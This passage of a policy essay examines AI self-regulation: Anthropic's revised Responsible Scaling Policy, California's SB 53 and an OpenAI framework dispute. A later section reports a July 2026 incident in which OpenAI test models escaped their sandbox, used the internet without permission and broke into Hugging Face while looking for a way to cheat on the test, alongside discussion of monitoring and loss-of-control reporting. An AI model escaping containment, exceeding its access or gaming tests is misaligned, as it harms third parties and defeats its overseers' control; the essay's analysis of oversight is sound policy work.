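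Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies keep such promises. They studied American factories subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. The government offers lower penalties to companies that do this. Factories were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had volunteered without an explicit threat. Factories with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through.

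A companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short), found that accidents and other abnormal events causing toxic pollution fell on average at self-policing facilities. The evidence was strong for facilities with clean records, which needed self-regulation least, but there was none for those with bad records. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

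These results apply only partly to AI. Every factory in the second study was subject to a binding law as well as its own promises, and inspectors could visit. The White House commitments had neither a binding law nor inspectors behind them, so they resemble early Responsible Care more closely, and its record is a reason to expect little from them. The law also required chemical plants to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. AI has no comparable record of outcomes, and because nearly every leading American developer is among the 16 signatories, researchers have few similar companies outside the group to compare them with. The harms also differ in how often they occur, since a factory pollutes every day but a company with poor security may go years before anyone steals a model.

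Some of the White House promises would still be easy to check without the companies' help. Researchers could generate 1,000 images with each company's model, crop and compress them as people do online, and count how many still carry a detectable mark. They could also report flaws and measure how long the companies take to fix them. Checking the security of model weights requires someone inside the company, perhaps one of the auditors that developers have agreed to hire by the end of 2026. Whether such an auditor reports bad news may depend on who chooses and pays them, as it did in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

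## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: rules the company can rewrite

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, whereas the wording of the White House commitments stayed as the companies had signed it. Anthropic has revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times since publishing the first version in September 2023. It publishes each version with a list of changes, so outsiders can see how the policy's limits have changed.

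### Thresholds and who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers catastrophic risks and has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic applied both to Claude Fable 5.1. The third concerns models with so much access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth concerns models that automate research, especially AI research, because faster AI research would make the other dangers arrive sooner.

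Anthropic will treat the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will do the same if the rate of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, their combined growth is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold.

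For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ a lot. At the higher weapons threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses at the lower one, extended to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require security good enough to stop most attacks by the leading state hacking groups.

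Anthropic's own experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to represent the public interest. The officer also proposes amendments, interprets the policy and receives staff reports of breaches, though staff can go to another executive instead. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that competitors' models pose anyway.

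Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so it influences whether review is required. The Trust can request a review at any time, however, and must approve the reviewers. About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

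The Trust is more independent than the board. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. A special class of shares lets them elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. But Anthropic chose the first trustees, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The board has included chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, as well as directors elected by the Trust, such as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

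The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. The Trust's power to approve outside reviewers comes from the policy, so the board could remove it by amendment. Trustees who objected could replace the directors they elect, but that would be a drastic response to a dispute over one clause.

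Staff can criticise the company in public because Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. Since Anthropic went public in November 2026, investors have also been able to sue if it misleads them about the policy. Neither public criticism nor the threat of lawsuits prevents Anthropic from openly weakening the policy.

### Nine versions in under three years

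The table relies mainly on the policy's own list of changes. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the original promise to pause.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Set safeguards for each level of capability and promised to pause if they were not ready in time | To keep catastrophic risk acceptable |
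| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI research; replaced fixed tests with a general case that a model is far from a threshold; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three | Fixed tests go out of date, and the short interval led to rushed work |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define tests one level in advance | Capabilities do not come in neat levels |
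| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring this level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders | The main danger was misuse by many users, not theft by a few employees |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Removed the promise to pause whatever competitors do; added Risk Reports and public safety goals | One developer cannot control the whole industry's risk |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified the research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
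| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve reviewers | None in the list of changes |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the higher weapons threshold | To match the feared threat better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Redefined the research threshold; guaranteed fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance; required Anthropic to disclose redactions | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was too sensitive to share so widely |

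Anthropic loosened some of its rules after gaining experience with them. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It concluded that three months was too short for good testing and extended the interval to six. That conclusion is plausible, but the company still relaxed a rule after breaking it.

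The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend, because Anthropic relaxed its security standard just before having to meet it. On 14 May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The reason Anthropic gave for the change may still be sound.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did, though earlier versions warned that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer raced ahead without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026. The policy still sets out the safeguards Anthropic thinks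 the industry needs, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic gives the familiar reason that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It says it would then also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic replaced its old promise to delay with two conditional ones, both for models that cross the research threshold. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every developer with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay if necessary to match its competitors' precautions. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

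Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, when a firm limit would be most valuable. The promise about being in the lead may seldom apply. Amodei himself says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Anthropic's reasoning fails if every company adopts it. Suppose three developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a total of about 3%. Each can truthfully say that if it alone stopped, a risk of about 2% would remain. If all three continue for that reason, the risk stays at about 3%. Anthropic recognises this and writes in the policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge every leading developer's case for safety.

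Critics also dispute the assumption that a unilateral pause would achieve little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, calls for AI research to be paused as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. It is uncertain whether China would respond, and also whether others would carry on, as Anthropic predicts. Lifland would rather give the government the power to block dangerous models, despite "many huge problems", than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

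### What self-written rules can do better

Anthropic ran the tests and learned that the interval between them was too short. A legislature that had fixed the interval and the tests in 2023 would have learned this later, if at all, and would have needed a new law to correct them. Anthropic took about five weeks to clarify version 3.0 after readers pointed out ambiguities.

Other companies can also copy a good rule. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. His evidence is his own experience as chief executive, but OpenAI and Google did publish safety frameworks within nine months of Anthropic's. Governments also had a part in this, since sixteen companies promised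 them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks.

Lawmakers can build on rules that companies have already tried. GovAI notes that companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. This may be the greatest benefit of self-written rules, because a law can outlast a company's willingness to restrain itself. But basing laws on these frameworks also gives companies influence over what lawmakers consider normal, and a company that weakens its framework may lower the standard that later laws adopt.

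The Race to the Top is in tension with the removal of the pause promise. If competitors copy Anthropic's good practices, some might copy a pause, but Anthropic's case for removing the promise assumes that they wouldn't. The two ideas are compatible if companies copy easy precautions but not burdensome ones. In that case, self-written rules will spread testing methods and reports more easily than limits on what a company may build.

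### Has Anthropic crossed its research threshold?

In August 2026, Anthropic stated in its public Risk Report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR, the outside group with access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

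METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the same evidence as showing that the company had already met that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

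Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. METR estimated, Ortutay reports, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the threshold covers AI capabilities in general, and its baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research.

Anthropic had also changed the definition. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, clarifies that a model does not cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady. This makes sense for a threshold intended to detect runaway acceleration. But METR's review covered the models Anthropic had a week later, on 15 July, and it is unclear whether the old definition would have given a different answer.

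Under the policy, crossing the threshold would make outside review of a heavily redacted report compulsory and could trigger the two conditional promises to delay. Anthropic invited METR to review its work before it was required to, and METR has shown that it will criticise the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the February report does not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

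However, the public has to take much of METR's autumn findings on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that might speed up competitors' work, which is a reasonable aim for both business and safety. In September, Amodei had conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

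### The statement and the delay of November 2026

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the removal of the pause promise among the organisers' specific charges. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included Nobel laureates, safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

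The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly" weakened its pledges. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic (2026) announced and explained in a public post, but the company did weaken its pledge to pause. The range of signatories shows how widely people distrust the company, though few of them can have inside knowledge of its models.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

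As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to impose a longer wait on all leading developers.

The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic keeps to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, he expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

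Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because competitors are so close behind. He and Lifland can both be right, since Amodei is describing how much the delay hurts the company and Lifland how much it postpones dangerous AI. The delay also gives staff time to improve security and alignment, and Lifland's estimate does not measure how much safer the next model will be. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) regards the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. The waits would total only 12 weeks even over the six further generations of Claude that he imagines.

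The policy required neither the delay nor the wait, so they are not evidence that the rules restrain Anthropic. Both measures came less than two weeks after the statement, which is consistent with Teubner's view that companies limit themselves under outside pressure. But Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Ortutay reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, so investors, at least, did not punish the company for it.

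### Learning or retreat?

Early thresholds are partly guesswork, so amendments are not suspicious in themselves. Several of Anthropic's made the policy stricter, including the addition of thresholds for new dangers in 2024 and 2025. The 2026 changes clearly improved reporting and review, through measures such as the Risk Reports and the Trust's new powers, but their main drawback was the removal of a limit on what the company may build. Outsiders can now learn more about Anthropic's decisions but have less of a fixed standard for judging them.

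The reasons Anthropic gives for a change are one clue to its motive. An amendment that responds to evidence about the danger or the tests, as the longer testing interval did, suggests that the company is learning. Anthropic removed the pause promise mainly in response to what competitors might do. It may have learned something true about competition, but it had not found that its models were less dangerous than it had thought. On 10 February, two weeks before it published the rewritten policy, it wrote that confidently ruling out one of its research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult".

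The timing does not prove that the difficulty caused the rewrite. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but it still published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed it. Dated internal documents would be better evidence. If staff proposed the change long before any model came near the limit, that would suggest the company was learning, whereas a proposal that first appeared when a model was about to fail, or that the company's own safety researchers opposed, would suggest it was retreating. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees', and they could look for such documents if their terms allowed it.

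It would also help if Anthropic published in advance, for each threshold, what finding would justify raising it. The January decision on whether to extend the training delay offers an early test, but only if the company states beforehand what progress it needs to see, because otherwise it can call almost any progress satisfactory.

Anthropic could also make it harder to avoid a rule by amending it. When members of Congress change their own pay, the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution delays the change until after the next House election. Similarly, a developer could apply a weaker rule only to models whose training starts after the amendment, but apply a stricter rule immediately. It could still revise its rules as it learned more, but it could not loosen a limit to allow a model it had already built.

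This would sometimes hold back a safe model because of a badly written rule, so the policy would need an exception for genuine mistakes. The Trust would be a better judge of those than the executives who want to release the model. The delay and the Trust's veto would also need protection from amendment, or the board could remove them and then weaken the rule. Anthropic could write both into its corporate charter, which directors cannot change without a shareholder vote, but shareholders may have even more to gain from a release than directors.

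## OpenAI and California's SB 53: a law that enforces a company's own rules

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, a California law already required the largest AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The law did not prevent this, because it lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Legal scholars use the term "enforced self-regulation" for arrangements in which a company writes its own rules and the state makes them binding.

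In a 1982 article on corporate crime, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that the law enforce rules companies write for themselves. Each company would write rules for its own circumstances and submit them to a regulator, which would approve them or send them back if they were too weak. Citizens' groups could comment before the regulator decided. A compliance unit inside the company would do most of the checking, and government inspectors would audit the unit. The unit's head would have to tell the regulator whenever management overruled the unit. Breaking an approved rule would be an offence.

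Braithwaite recognized that under his scheme regulators would have to read many rulebooks, and companies would try to write rules that were easy to evade. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), he and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres treated enforced self-regulation as one step in an escalating series. A regulator would begin by trusting an industry to regulate itself, move to enforced self-regulation if companies abused that trust, and impose its own detailed rules if they abused it again. Like reflexive law, enforced self-regulation leaves the content of the rules to the company, but it relies more on punishment.

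### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes a company's own rules binding but leaves out much of the supervision that Braithwaite wanted. The law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped make a weapon or escaped its developer's control. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testers and its own internal use of its models. The law does not specify how low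 the thresholds must be or how strong the safeguards must be. A company could apparently satisfy the clause on outside testers by saying it uses them when it sees fit.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

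Employees who work on these risks can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that must have a framework.

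A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Late amendments had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protection.

| Question | Braithwaite's proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The company, subject to a regulator's approval | The company |
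| Who checks compliance? | A compliance unit in the company, which government inspectors audit | The company, though its employees can report breaches |
| Who can change or waive the rules? | The company, subject to a regulator's approval | The company, if it publishes material changes and its reasons |
| Who can impose a consequence? | The state can prosecute | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation |

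Nobody in government has to approve a framework, so a dispute about what one of its rules means may not come up until a company has a model ready to release.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates models as High or Critical in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated the model as High for cyberattacks, the first time it had done so for any model. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was this capable, but the model had passed all three relevant tests and the company could not rule it out.

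OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for cyberattacks, in case the model acts against the company's wishes while its own staff are using it. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards and had therefore broken its framework and the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

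OpenAI replied that it had complied. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

The disputed rule is in a table. According to the column on the risks of a High rating, a model that could get around OpenAI's controls would be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The next column lists the safeguards OpenAI must have and does not mention autonomy.

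OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose. The framework calls its safeguards "risk-specific", and in this row only the risk that depends on autonomy calls for protection against misalignment. But the safeguards column includes other conditions, such as "for external deployment", so its drafters could easily have added one about autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. It was published ten months before the dispute began, so it was not written to support either side. The wording favours the Midas Project's reading, although OpenAI may well have meant what it says it meant.

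Even under OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, backed by its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its challenges that required planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack, but US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours.

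OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It assumed the model had the hacking ability because it could not rule it out, but assumed the model lacked autonomy because its tests had not shown any. If it had applied the hacking standard to autonomy too, it would probably have needed the safeguards under either reading. OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

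### Who interprets a rule that the company wrote?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the framework and makes recommendations to the top executives, who decide. Under SB 53, the attorney general can disagree and ask a court to settle the matter. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. If the office looks into a complaint and decides not to sue, the public may never learn why.

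In contract law, courts often read an unclear clause against the party that drafted it, as when an insurer words an exclusion badly. By contrast, American courts have traditionally deferred to a government agency's reading of its own regulations. Critics objected that this rewarded agencies for writing vague rules and deciding later what they meant. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court kept the practice but limited it to rules that remain genuinely ambiguous after a court has tried every ordinary method of interpretation.

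A company has a weaker claim to deference than an agency, because it has a financial interest in the answer and voters cannot hold it to account. Courts usually hesitate to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule, since people need fair warning of what is illegal, but that concern has less force when the defendant wrote the rule and could have clarified it at any time. The law's good-faith exception wouldn't help OpenAI much either, because it protects reasonable statements about compliance but not a failure to comply.

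The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before releasing the model. As with amendments to Anthropic's policy, it would be sensible for a later correction to apply only to later models.

Making frameworks binding also gives companies a reason to write less demanding ones. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI names this document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under SB 53. The two overlap, and OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and may go further than the law requires.

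The legal document is weaker than the Preparedness Framework in places. Both define the most dangerous level of hacking ability in nearly the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In the legal document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not deploy a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. The legal document also omits the disputed rule about misalignment safeguards. The attorney general could still sue if OpenAI misled the public about the Preparedness Framework, but would find it harder to punish the company simply for not following it.

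Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 requires very little of companies. He said a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary instead of violating it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Copies of the models escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for a way to cheat on the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity.

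The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the 28 July update, which comes from the company's first public account (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices a model using the internet and an improvised message board without permission. The leaders who handle the July problems do not realise how significant this is. |
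| 4–8 July | The models' activity causes an outage. The security team repairs the damage and tests resume, but by 8 July the models have found another way out. |
| 10–12 July | The models break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion, discloses it to the public. |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the models' activity. It makes the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July and announces its involvement the next day. |
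| 28 July | OpenAI reports that the models also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. |

OpenAI was slow to understand what had happened, but told the public within about a day once it did. It already had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. The company later found that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

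The February dispute was about a different model and everyday internal use rather than tests, but it involved the same kind of danger. OpenAI had also written in the system card that it needed better protection before its models became more capable.

### Why the law did not require a report

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from loss of control over a model and the other from tampering with or theft of its weights. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and the break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of that.

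The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It requires no injury but excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this exclusion covered OpenAI's test.

That conclusion is open to question. OpenAI designed the test to see whether its models could break into the software it gave them, not whether they would deceive OpenAI and escape. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion does not apply, but would still have to show that the models' methods were deceptive and revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" about loss of control would help show the higher risk. But the developer first decides whether an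 incident is reportable, and the state may not hear of one that the developer considers exempt.

A federal bill has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the break-in as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, their bill would require developers to report a loss of control unless it happened during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill was drafted before the incident became public.

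There are good reasons to treat tests differently. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to find it, and if they had to report every instance, they might test less and regulators would get more reports than they could handle. These reasons don't apply once a model gets outside the test environment and damages someone else's systems.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Their announcements suggest that the problem was not limited to one company. They also suggest that companies may keep such incidents secret until a competitor discloses one, though Anthropic and Meta may have found theirs only by checking after OpenAI's announcement. KQED notes that other developers' silence does not mean their models have never escaped.

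### Pause, new rules and another dispute

Soon after the discovery, OpenAI stopped research in which models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restarted it piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error) for the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

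OpenAI also began to require monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If the system raises a top-level alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models. It promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, and said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

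Meanwhile, critics were again disputing what the framework required. The Midas Project and the advocacy group Encode argued that the models in the July incident had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated Sol as High. Its August posts give no rating for the research model, which it locked away after the incident.

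On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the break-in. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, but let the rest continue. The framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that its new requirements were such a standard, but it had written them itself, and outsiders had no agreed text to compare them with. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

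### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and protect their systems better throughout development. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had fought an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and had not supported SB 53 until he signed it.

OpenAI wanted to define serious incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but probably not what OpenAI's staff saw in May, when the models were breaking the company's rules on its own systems and a warning would have been most useful.

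OpenAI presents such requests as part of "reverse federalism", which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes as writing state laws, including SB 53, into a national framework. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that this sounded like ordinary federalism and found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny". But he welcomed the request, because many policymakers still did not realise that a model could be dangerous before its release.

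Others suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, argued that the new duties could create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had made much the same point a year earlier, when it warned Newsom that start-ups often cannot afford to comply. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider saw a marketing advantage, because OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and also take credit for slowing them down.

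Kimura accepted that the request could serve OpenAI's interests and still be necessary for safety. How much the new duties would protect OpenAI from competition depends on which companies they covered. If California applied them only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as it does with frameworks, most start-ups would be exempt. OpenAI had also begun much of this monitoring before it made the request. A law would help OpenAI by imposing the cost on its large competitors, but it would also stop OpenAI from quietly dropping the monitoring once the cost became inconvenient.

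The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. Any change not passed by the end of the session on 31 August would have to wait for the new legislature, which first meets on 7 December.

### What the law could reach

Before SB 53, a group like the Midas Project could do little more than embarrass a company that ignored its own framework. Such a group can now ask the attorney general to sue. The ban on misleading statements may also have encouraged OpenAI to explain in the system card how it read the disputed rule, which let critics challenge that reading. A company that valued transparency might have done so anyway.

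In August, OpenAI held up its largest training run and paid for extra monitoring, which must have cost far more than a $1 million fine. Publicity and alarm at what the models had done are likelier causes than the threat of that fine. The publicity began when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network, SB 53 would not have required the company to tell the public anything. The state might have learned something from the confidential summaries on internal use, but the company writes those, and the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect OpenAI's systems.

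California left out an approval stage, which would have been most useful in the February dispute. An official who read the framework in advance could have asked whether the misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy, and OpenAI would have had to answer before it had a model to release. But the official would have needed enough expertise to notice the problem, and most governments have few people with that expertise.

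Approval would have done less to prevent the July break-in, because the problem then was that one team's knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. A duty to report near misses might have helped. A 15-day deadline starting when staff first saw the models on the internet in late May would have expired in mid-June, about a month before the break-in. Even if the state had done nothing with the report, writing it would have required someone at OpenAI to find out what the models were doing.

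## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: employers decide whether it applies

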